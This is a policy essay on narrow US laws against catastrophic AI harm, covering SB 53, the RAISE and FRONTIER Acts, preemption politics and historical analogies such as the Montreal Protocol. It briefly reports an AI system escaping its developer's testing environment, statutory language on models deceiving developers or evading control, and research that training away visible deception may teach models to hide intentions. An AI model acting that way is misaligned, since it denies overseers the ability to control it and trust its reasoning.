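The FRONTIER Act's one-way rule seems to be a mistake, at least for compute. The bill requires the official to consider advances in algorithms, but those advances mostly reduce the compute that dangerous models need, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The bill's sponsors may fear that an ambitious regulator would extend the law to small companies. The rule does prevent that, but it also means that Congress must act each time the threshold is too high.

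A test of what a model can do would track the danger more closely than any of these numbers. Anthropic suggests in its framework that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense than one based on training compute. But a developer learns a model's capabilities only after training it, and a company that wanted to avoid regulation would have a reason to test its models badly.

### Bans defined by outcome

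Because proxies become less accurate over time, a legislature could instead ban systems based on the disaster they could cause, with a single sentence such as "No one may build an AI system that could cause human extinction." Nobody could avoid this rule by training a smaller model. One part of the Sanders bill's definition of superintelligence comes close to this rule, covering systems that can plan and carry out humanity's destruction.

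The word "could" is a problem because a company deciding whether to start a training run needs to know how likely extinction must be before the ban applies, and how to measure that likelihood. If any chance above zero is enough, the ban may cover most advanced software. If the chance has to be substantial, the company and the prosecutor will each find experts who support their side, and there are no past extinctions to settle the argument. The ban might therefore stop safe work at cautious companies without stopping reckless ones that sincerely believe they are obeying the law.

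In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a federal criminal provision for a related reason. The provision lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The court found it too vague because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime, estimate how dangerous it was, and decide how much danger was enough. It also said that judges can apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did. A ban on systems that could cause extinction would fall somewhere between these cases, because the defendant actually built the system but a court would have to imagine the future danger. Vagueness matters most for a law like the Sanders bill, which threatens people with prison, because courts tolerate more of it in civil penalties.

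Weighing risks against benefits doesn't solve the problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is worth $100 billion to the public and the verifier values each life at $10 million. If the worst case is a pandemic that kills a million people, the loss is $10 trillion, and the model passes if the chance is below 1%. Experts might be able to usefully estimate that chance. If the worst case is the death of all eight billion people, the loss is $80 quadrillion, and the limit falls to about one in 800,000. There is no known method for determining whether a model's risk of causing extinction is above or below that limit.

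A duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, is more workable, and SB 1047 used this approach. Mowshowitz points out that reasonable care is the default standard in common law and that no developer would have had to prove its model safe. A jury can compare a company's precautions with those of its competitors even if it can't calculate the probability of a catastrophe. But if every company is careless in the same way, this comparison may make each of them look reasonable.

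Drafters can base a rule on a measurable feature such as training compute, which is easy to apply but may gradually miss its target, or on the outcome itself, which stays on target but is very hard to apply. SB 53 avoids this choice by using compute and revenue to determine who has duties, and the outcome only to describe what their documents must discuss. This is sensible drafting, but it is possible only because the duties are so light, since a law that stopped dangerous models would need someone to decide which models are dangerous.

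### The Binance theft under SB 53

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The hackers had prepared for months, partly through sham job interviews, and they hijacked one of Binance's AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

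The loss was more than six times SB 53's threshold for property. The table applies each part of the definition to it.

| Part of the definition | The Binance theft | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable and material risk | Hackers have been robbing exchanges for years | Probably |
| A frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model | Binance is not a frontier developer, but the company that supplied the underlying model might be | Only if training took over 10²⁶ operations |
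| The model materially contributes | The tool was one step among many | Debatable |
| Over $1 billion in lost property | $6.3 billion; intangible property counts | Yes |
| A single incident | Long preparation, but one theft | Probably |
| Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | None | No |
| A cyberattack or theft by the model with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | People planned and directed the attack | Probably not |
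| The model evades its developer's or user's control | The hackers took control of the tool | Probably not |

All of the first five parts must be met, along with at least one of the last three. The theft most likely doesn't qualify, because it fits none of the three kinds of conduct described in those last parts.

The natural reading of the clause on oversight is that any human direction, including a thief's, takes an attack outside it. A lawyer could still argue that the hackers' attack is covered, because the clause doesn't specify whose oversight counts. Nobody at Binance was supervising the tool while the hackers used it, so it arguably acted without meaningful supervision.

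The clause on evading control gives the lawyer a better argument, because Binance was the tool's user and lost control of it. But the clause describes something the model does, and a tool that obeys the wrong person hasn't evaded anyone's control. SB 53 also instructs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which would help the lawyer. However, the legislature's stated purpose was transparency about the most advanced models, and it is unclear that stretching the definition to cover this kind of bank robbery would serve that purpose.

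Even if a court accepted one of these arguments, the consequences would be small. The model's developer would have had to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. The maximum penalty for not reporting it is $1 million, about one six-thousandth of the loss. SB 53 provides no compensation for anyone who lost money.

If an AI agent had found the weakness and emptied the accounts without anyone directing it, and had taken only $1.1 billion, the clause on unsupervised cyberattacks and thefts would apply, provided the model was large enough. SB 53's definition thus depends on how the harm happens at least as much as on its size. This is reasonable for a law about AI, because North Korean theft is already a crime and a company that trains language models may be unable to prevent a customer from leaving its tools badly protected.

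The other texts might treat the theft differently. The FRONTIER Act covers assistance with cyber weapons but doesn't define the term. SB 1047 had a final category for other grave harms of comparable severity, which could have included a theft like this one if the model had caused or materially enabled it. An open category covers disasters the drafters didn't think of, but it leaves companies unsure what else it includes. Under the European act, serious harm to property can count as a serious incident without any minimum in euros.

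### What the definitions leave out

The single-incident requirement excludes slow harms, however large. If a model contributed to 40 deaths in each of 1,000 separate incidents, 40,000 people would die and none of the incidents would reach the threshold. Kasirzadeh describes an accumulative route to catastrophe that consists of disruptions like these. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act also exclude lost equity value, so if trading agents caused a crash that wiped a trillion dollars off share prices, none of that loss would count.

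Removing the words "single incident" would extend the definition to ordinary product safety, and the law would no longer be narrow. Over several years, a product with hundreds of millions of users will probably play some part in more than 50 deaths, as cars and painkillers do.

All three texts also exclude the lawful activity of the federal government. States have little power to regulate federal agencies, which may explain the exclusion in California and New York. Congress does have that power, but the FRONTIER Act contains the same wording. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. These definitions would therefore not cover a federal government that used frontier models to watch its critics, as long as it had made the surveillance legal.

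SB 53 only partly covers models that a company keeps for internal use. It requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new model, which means making the model available to a third party. A company can therefore use its strongest model for its own research indefinitely without publishing that report. Its framework must still describe how it manages the risks of internal use, and it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. The summaries are confidential and due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company chooses, whereas in New York the state office has to agree to the schedule.

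The gap in incident reporting is larger. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, late amendments narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in actual harm. Under the final text of SB 53, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights to the state only if it results in death or injury, so a theft by a foreign intelligence service would not have to be reported if nobody was hurt. The same condition applies to losing control of a model, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

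The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for both theft and loss of control. Its verifiers would examine internal use, and its emergency orders could restrict a model before any customer had access to it. Hashim, who is otherwise very critical of Anthropic's draft, thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act's provisions for security, models that escape containment and AI systems that do AI research.

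## Whether narrow bills are easier to agree on and pass

Legislators in three states, two members of Congress and an AI company have all described the worst AI harms in nearly the same words. People who disagree about the future can evidently agree on a list of disasters, though they have found it harder to settle on what to do about them. By early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted narrow laws, a governor had vetoed a stricter one, and Congress had passed nothing comparable.

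### From SB 1047 to three state laws

When Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he agreed with its supporters that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, so it covered large models even if people used them only for simple tasks, and left out smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. Part of his objection was that the bill covered too little, which counts against the view that narrow bills are naturally easier to pass.

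Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, tried again with SB 53, and Newsom signed it a year after the veto. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted, SB 53 and similar bills elsewhere left out some of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, such as liability for developers. These lighter duties better explain why Newsom signed SB 53 after rejecting SB 1047 than breadth does, since both bills target much the same disasters.

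New York followed a similar course. Its legislature passed the RAISE bill in June 2025, which would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. Governor Hochul then obtained amendments, and the law now mostly requires what SB 53 does. Illinois went slightly further in 2026 by adding outside audits.

Narrow laws are also a tiny part of the AI laws states enact. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were two of almost 150 state AI laws in 2025, and most of the others dealt with ordinary harms. This shows that legislators can agree on AI laws without the prospect of mass deaths. Comparing success rates would also require knowing how many frontier bills failed that year.

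### Salib's puzzle

In June 2025, when the RAISE bill still needed Hochul's signature, Salib called it puzzling that Frazier, Ball and Rozenshtein wanted targeted law but opposed the actual bills. He considers the three among the most honest writers on the subject.

Frazier had four objections to the RAISE bill. The penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones. The state's attorney general would have few resources and might use them badly. Words such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were ambiguous. There might also be too few independent auditors. Ball and Rozenshtein had made similar objections to SB 1047, and added that one state's attitude to risk may not represent the country's.

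Their explanation is that they want a better law from a different legislature. This is reasonable, since AI companies sell the same models in every state and a California law affects people in Ohio who never voted for it. The worry about enforcement is also serious, and some supporters of state laws share it, including Charlie Bullock, who wrote *Radical Optionality* with Winter. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) points out that AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors under the Illinois law, so the auditors will compete to be undemanding. He doubts that the state has the capacity to prevent this.

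Salib replied that rejecting a decent bill makes sense only if you can describe a better one and have reason to expect Congress to pass it, and he saw little of either. He added that a first state law can't create a confusing patchwork, that other states could copy it, and that Congress could override state laws later if they became a problem.

Events have mostly supported him. New York and Illinois did copy California, and by Bullock's account the transparency rules in the three laws are substantially identical. Some transparency provisions in the first serious federal draft, which appeared in June 2026, came almost word for word from SB 53. The state law seems to have helped the federal effort by giving it a text to start from. Salib also predicted no federal action on AI safety anytime soon. He was right that Congress would not quickly pass a law, though it produced a bill sooner than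 he expected.

Salib was less clearly right that the objections could apply to any law. Ball later supported SB 53, which has no general duty to act reasonably and so avoids much of the vagueness he had criticized. A drafter could also meet Frazier's condition that a law have an expiry date. Both men seem to have had particular provisions in mind, although they left the country with no law while they waited for better provisions.

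### The 99–1 vote

Within weeks, the Senate voted on the federal ban on state AI laws that all three writers favored. The House had put the ban into a large budget bill as a ten-year moratorium. On July 1, 2025, the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, after opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

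The vote tally overstates the agreement. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, thought the fight was much closer than the tally suggested. His *A Moving Target* describes a coalition that ran from Marjorie Taylor Greene on the right to Elizabeth Warren on the left.

Such a coalition is limited evidence that people can agree on a narrow bill without sharing a theory, because its members agreed to let states keep legislating on every AI subject, including children's chatbots and performers' voices. They did not endorse a law against catastrophes, and some might have opposed one.

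Leicht argued against the narrow position, writing that opponents of the moratorium would have had an easier time if they could have said what broad legislation they wanted. In his view, a politician who warns that AI is the riskiest thing ever to happen and then asks for some reporting rules sounds unconvincing, and other politicians have little reason to take up the cause. He granted that some supporters will prefer the smallest possible request. His argument is about what attracts the people who do the early work on a bill, but he offered no data on this.

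After the vote, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported a second Republican attempt that November. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws and tying federal funding to states' compliance, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

### How preemption turns a narrow bill into a broad bargain

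A federal bill that only adds duties for a few AI companies gives those companies, and politicians who dislike regulation, little reason to support it. Adding preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, gives them a reason, because companies get one set of rules in place of many in exchange for the new duties. But state AI laws cover a wide range of subjects, so a broad preemption clause gives everyone who cares about those subjects a reason to care about a bill that is otherwise about catastrophes.

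Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor a bill that preempted state laws. Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had unprecedented hacking abilities. On June 4 they published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which ran to 269 pages, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock counted 45 sections, on subjects as varied as safety audits, AI lessons in schools and labor market statistics.

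For three years, the draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office tried to reassure people in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), which said the three frontier safety laws would become national standards. It named only two other laws that the draft would override, both from California. One requires developers to summarize their training data, and the other requires them to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. Only one of the two would be overridden entirely. States could still regulate how people use AI after its release.

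Bullock thinks courts would go further, because they tend to consider what a law does as well as what it is called. California banned the sale of meat from pigs that slaughterhouses had treated inhumanely. The Supreme Court held that the ban was in effect an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could give. A state law on children's chatbots could fail in the same way, even if it addresses the businesses that run them, because a company might have to change how it trains the model to comply. Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child abuse images would almost certainly be struck down.

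The response focused mainly on the preemption clause. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Its president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn the existing floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed it because he thought it preempted far more than it protected. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get out of committee.

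Congress could avoid this problem by setting a federal floor, which would let states add stricter rules. Gabriel Weinberg prefers that design and wants Congress to deal with the risks it is best placed to handle, such as existential safety. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, he also observes that Congress has passed narrow technology laws, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images shared without consent, but no comprehensive one for a generation. A floor would remove most of the opposition from the states' defenders, but it would also remove the main thing Obernolte's side gets from the deal.

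Bullock proposes "one-to-one" preemption as a compromise, in which a federal rule on audits would override only state rules on the same kind of audits. He thought most groups that opposed the draft would accept that. He considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought that without this change it would be worse than nothing, because it would also block the stronger state laws he expects between 2027 and 2029.

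### Seven weeks later

Obernolte and Trahan tested Bullock's prediction in July by introducing the FRONTIER Act, which kept the draft's provisions on catastrophic risk and dropped those on schools and labor statistics. According to a summary from Trahan's office, the bill would preempt state laws only on the subjects it regulates and would leave state laws protecting minors in place.

Several critics changed their minds. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the draft because of its preemption clause but later called the bill the best proposal so far, according to Lori Trahan's office in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he thought passing it would be hard. Leicht had doubts about small requests but said the bill was worth going for.

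This is the best evidence in the record that narrowing a bill wins support, because the sponsors, the Congress and much of the text stayed the same. But much of the praise comes from *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a release from Lori Trahan's office, which had an incentive to choose favorable quotations. One of the people it quotes, Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute, praised the sponsors for strengthening the bill, so some supporters may have liked the added strength more than the narrower scope.

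Narrowing also won support from outside groups rather than from more legislators. Six House members, three from each party, released the June draft. The House bill had the same six sponsors and was still in committee in September.

Some opposition remained. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to preemption and said that whistleblowers would have nowhere to report violations. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready. This could matter a good deal because the bill gives officials 180 days to write several of the rules its duties depend on.

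### The Senate talks and the September warnings

In September 2026, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that the companies' products might threaten human existence, and politicians of both parties responded. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a federal program to evaluate advanced AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had a House bill to require a human-operated "kill switch".

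The most important talks were among Senate majority leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized the terms that aides and a lobbyist had described to Reuters. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. The senators were also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The bill would override state AI laws, which revived the bargain over preemption.

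A duty of care was also central to SB 1047. Two years after a Democratic governor vetoed that bill, the Republican leader of the Senate was negotiating over a similar duty and also over a power to block models. The subject was just as narrow in 2024. The main changes since then were in the models and in how frightened people were of them.

Fear did not lead to agreement, though. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the industry's concerns were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted industry to lead. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was weak.

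Popper's argument about shared evils doesn't settle how likely the disasters are or whom to trust to prevent them, and these politicians disagree about both. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the senators had published no text by mid-September and that the window for action before the midterm elections was "essentially shut".

### After the midterms

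Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act in the last weeks of the session, the bill will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. House members also have other proposals, including Lieu's kill switch and the ban on superintelligence that Casar introduced with Sanders. Lieu had privately suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won the House.

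The new majority still needs 60 votes in the Senate for most bills, and then Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects these requirements to favor light rules that address core concerns. That is plausible, since Trump calls the danger a hoax and is unlikely to sign anything demanding. But the same requirements could also prevent any law from passing. Democrats who want a stronger law can wait for the next president, and until then they may see little reason to give up state laws in exchange for a weak federal standard.

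### What polls add

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and published the results in April 2025. Of those surveyed, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far.

Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. Nine percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

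Neither poll offered a choice between a law against catastrophes and one that also covers ordinary harms. Gallup's question combines safety with data security, so someone who worries only about identity theft would give the same answer as someone who worries about extinction. This may be why so many people agreed. Both polls also predate the alarms of 2026. They suggest that the public is not the main obstacle to a law, but they don't show whether a narrow law would be more popular than a broad one.

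### Why so few bills cannot settle the question

The main measures differ in several ways at once:

| Measure | Subject | What it would do | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Catastrophic harm | Impose a duty of care | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic harm | Require transparency | Law since 2025 |
| RAISE Act | Catastrophic harm | Require transparency, after amendment | Signed in 2025 |
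| Illinois law | Catastrophic harm | Require transparency and audits | Enacted in 2026 |
| Federal moratorium | All state AI laws | Block them for ten years | Removed from a budget bill, 99–1 |
| Great American AI Act | Many subjects | Require audits; override state laws on development | Replaced after seven weeks |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic harm | Require audits; allow emergency orders | Not passed |
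| Senate talks | Catastrophic harm | Impose a duty of care; allow the government to block models | No public text by mid-September |

All three successes are narrow, but so are three of the five other measures. The successes are also fairly undemanding, and all come from states with Democratic governors and legislatures. Eight cases are too few to tell which of these features mattered most. Bullock says states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws of any kind, so the choice of legislature may matter more than the wording.

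The effect of lobbying is hard to separate from the effect of the bills' content. Large AI companies fought SB 1047 harder than SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. If SB 53 passed because companies tolerated it, they may have done so because it required so little of them, and its narrow subject might have made no difference.

The effects of timing and alarm are just as hard to separate from the effect of breadth. In the seven weeks between the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. In the week the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, an AI system escaped from its developer's testing environment, and Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, cited the escape as a reason for the bill. Some of the groups that came around in July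 might have become less opposed even to the old draft.

Crises also help broad bills pass. Solender's examples of what Congress passed after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol include $1.2 trillion for infrastructure, which was not a keyhole intervention.

A legislature could provide a better test by voting in the same session on two bills with identical duties and penalties, one limited to mass deaths and the other also covering ordinary harms. Pollsters could run a simpler version by describing one of the two bills, chosen at random, to each respondent. This would measure how a bill's scope affects voters' support, but not how lobbyists would respond.

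## Narrow laws against disaster in other fields

American AI laws are too few and too recent to show whether narrow laws prevent disasters, so people on several sides of the debate argue from older technologies. Four cases fit the question well. Two are treaties, on the ozone layer and biological weapons, and two are American rules, on private spaceflight and furniture. Opponents of AI regulation often cite the American cases, but their accounts are partly inaccurate.

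### The Montreal Protocol

CFCs are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. High in the atmosphere they release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to limit five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Even this short list was hard to settle. A drafting paper from UNEP, the UN's environment programme, shows that the lawyers preparing the text still didn't know whether it should cover halons.

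*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* set a mild first limit, requiring each country to keep its consumption of five CFCs at or below its 1986 level, with cuts to follow in the 1990s. To measure consumption, countries add up the tons of each chemical, weighted by how much ozone a ton destroys. They may not trade the listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Since 1990, a fund has helped poorer members pay to comply.

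The treaty also includes procedures for revising it. Scientists review the evidence at least every four years. Members can then tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a vote that binds all of them, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country must ratify. Members used both procedures in 1990. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991) records that they tightened the original controls and added more chemicals because new evidence had shown the controls were too weak. According to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, a later agreement set a 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs in developed countries.

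World production of ozone-depleting chemicals fell 98% between 1986 and 2016, from about 1.2 million tons to 23,000, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The ozone layer recovers much more slowly, and its condition varies from year to year with the weather. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) reported that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole had a deficit of 36.7 million tons of ozone at its peak, over a quarter smaller than the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The American weather agency NOAA (2026) attributes its size to the weather and says the long-term recovery is still on track.

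The treaty led many manufacturers to replace CFCs with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 its members agreed to phase down HFCs too, and UNEP expects this to cut their projected production and use by more than 80% over 30 years.

The Montreal Protocol is good evidence for starting with a short list. It is also evidence against stopping there, because the 1987 limits alone would have been too weak. The short list worked because the Protocol had a procedure for tightening it. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let officials loosen its compute threshold but not tighten it.

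### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, comes about as close as any international law to banning a catastrophe in one sentence. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban depends on purpose, vaccine research stays legal, and the treaty needs no list of germs to cover those first made after 1975.

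The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons program, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, a large city. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the program had continued. Matthew Meselson and colleagues investigated the outbreak after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, published in 1994, they counted at least 66 deaths and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. The program employed tens of thousands of people and violated the convention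 for almost two decades, and other governments couldn't prove it even after the leak killed dozens of people.

The number of countries the convention restrained is much harder to measure. Most countries have no known biological weapons program, but they might not have wanted one anyway, since germs are difficult to aim. The United States had given up its offensive program in 1969, before the convention existed. Members later tried to negotiate an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

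Governments easily agreed on this ban, but it did little to stop a powerful government that expected to get away with cheating. A one-sentence ban on AI systems that could cause extinction would have the same weakness unless it came with inspections like those in MIRI's draft treaty.

### The learning period for private spaceflight

In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from proposing most rules on the safety of people aboard private spacecraft, so that companies could try out designs before regulators settled on any. This "learning period" was supposed to last eight years, but Congress has extended it several times, most recently to January 1, 2028.

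Some rules applied all along. The FAA's *Human Space Flight* explains that the agency still protects people on the ground and in other aircraft. Operators must provide life support, train their crews and show that a vehicle works in a test flight before it carries passengers. They must tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. If a design or practice seriously injures someone aboard, or nearly does, the FAA may write a rule about it.

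According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), American companies had flown 51 such missions by May 2025 and no passenger had died. A test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo killed a crew member in 2014, and the FAA wrote no new rule afterward. That was the only catastrophic failure in 36 suborbital flights, a rate of 2.8%. With so few flights, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 14.5%. By comparison, American airlines had fewer than 0.15 accidents per 100,000 scheduled flights in 2023.

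It is doubtful that anyone learned much from the moratorium. The research organization RAND, which assessed the industry in 2023 at Congress's request, did not find that the moratorium had helped companies develop voluntary safety standards. Companies were reluctant to share safety data with competitors. The FAA suspects that the lack of regulation is one reason so few standards appeared. The operators disagree and unanimously defend the moratorium. A SpaceX executive warned that early rules could freeze the industry's designs.

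The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* presents the learning period as a proven model for blocking state AI laws and credits it with "tremendous growth and innovation". The numbers don't support this well. Flights with people aboard stayed rare for about 17 years, and there were more of them from 2021 to early 2025 than in all the years before. Most of the industry's recent growth has been in launches without people, to which the learning period doesn't apply. GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 112 of these in 2023, up from 32 in 2018, compared with 12 operations that carried people. NASA also sets its own safety standards for the companies that fly its astronauts, and requires designs with an estimated chance of losing the crew of at most 1 in 270.

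The comparison is also flawed because space passengers agree to the risk in writing, which the victims of an AI-assisted pandemic would have no chance to do. The 2004 law let passengers decide for themselves but protected bystanders from the start, so it looks more like a narrow law than a moratorium.

The main lesson for the narrow position is that waiting has option value only if lawmakers learn something in the meantime. If companies keep their data to themselves and nobody has to collect it, lawmakers can wait twenty years and learn little.

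### California's furniture standard

From 1975, a California standard called Technical Bulletin 117 required the foam inside furniture to withstand a small open flame for 12 seconds. The standard didn't name any chemical, and manufacturers could pass the test however they liked, although Kevin Frazier writes in *When Good Intentions Kill Cures* that the state insisted on flame retardants in certain furniture. Adding flame retardants to the foam was the cheap way to pass. Many companies then sold the same furniture across the country because a separate product line for California would have cost more.

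Heather Stapleton and colleagues tested foam from 102 American couches in 2012 and found flame retardants in 85% of them. The chemicals leak into household dust, which small children swallow. In 2008, Ami Zota and colleagues found that levels of one family of these chemicals in California house dust were 4 to 10 times those reported in earlier North American studies. Studies have linked some of the chemicals to hormone problems and slower development in children. Frazier writes of hundreds or thousands of children with severe health issues, but cites no study, and there seems to be no reliable count.

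The benefit was probably small. A 2011 review by Vytenis Babrauskas and colleagues found no measurable gain in fire safety. Furniture fires usually start on the fabric, and by the time the flame reaches the foam, it is much bigger than the one in the test.

Dickinson and Frazier are partly right that people only later understood the danger to health, but the chemists Arlene Blum and Bruce Ames warned as early as 1977 that a similar flame retardant in children's pajamas might cause cancer. California kept its test until 2013, then replaced it with one that checks whether the fabric smolders, which manufacturers can pass without added chemicals. Congress passed a law in 2020 making the new test a national standard, so California's rules influenced other states for the worse at first and later for the better.

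Technical Bulletin 117 had a single, serious purpose, but it still affected the health of people far from any fire. It measured a proxy for fire safety, and for decades the state did too little about how companies were passing the test. An AI law could cause a similar problem. If it required that a model's written reasoning contain no sign of deception, developers could train models until their reasoning showed none. Research from OpenAI suggests that such training may teach a model to hide its intentions.

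### The California Report

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three experts for advice on regulating AI. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out three months before he signed SB 53. It takes no position on any bill. Its principle is "trust but verify", and it bases much of its argument on history.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers can't rely only on harms that have already happened, and that careful comparisons with past cases also count as evidence. They look for critical junctures, moments when a different policy might have changed the outcome, and use documents from the time to work out what people knew. There are three main cases:

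- **The internet.** Its designers built it for a small community that trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the connected machines. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. By then the underlying weaknesses were hard to remove.
- **Tobacco.** Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the companies' own research agreed. The first federal rule, in 1966, required one mild line of warning on each pack, and weak federal regulation overrode stronger efforts by the states.
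- **Oil.** ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming quite accurately, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the case of the internet that early choices last and that the chance to influence them is limited in time. They conclude from tobacco and oil that transparency is necessary but not enough, because a company can distort evidence even when it is available. They therefore recommend independent checks on what companies say, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting incidents that begins with a narrow set of harms. SB 53 does only part of this, since it doesn't require outside audits.

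The argument for transparency is the stronger of the two. AI companies know more about their models than anyone else and have an interest in selling them. Some commenters on a draft objected that AI companies are more open about safety than tobacco and oil companies were. Bommasani and colleagues agree that the motives may differ, but this is no reason to skip the checks.

The argument for acting early depends more on the choice of cases. The warnings about smoking and the climate turned out to be right. A fair test would also include early rules that responded to a false alarm or did harm, as Technical Bulletin 117 did. The report adds three short success stories, on pesticides, building codes and seat belts, but these don't show that governments must act early either. The federal government required seat belts in new cars nine years after Volvo introduced the modern design, and building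 codes improved through a lot of trial and error.

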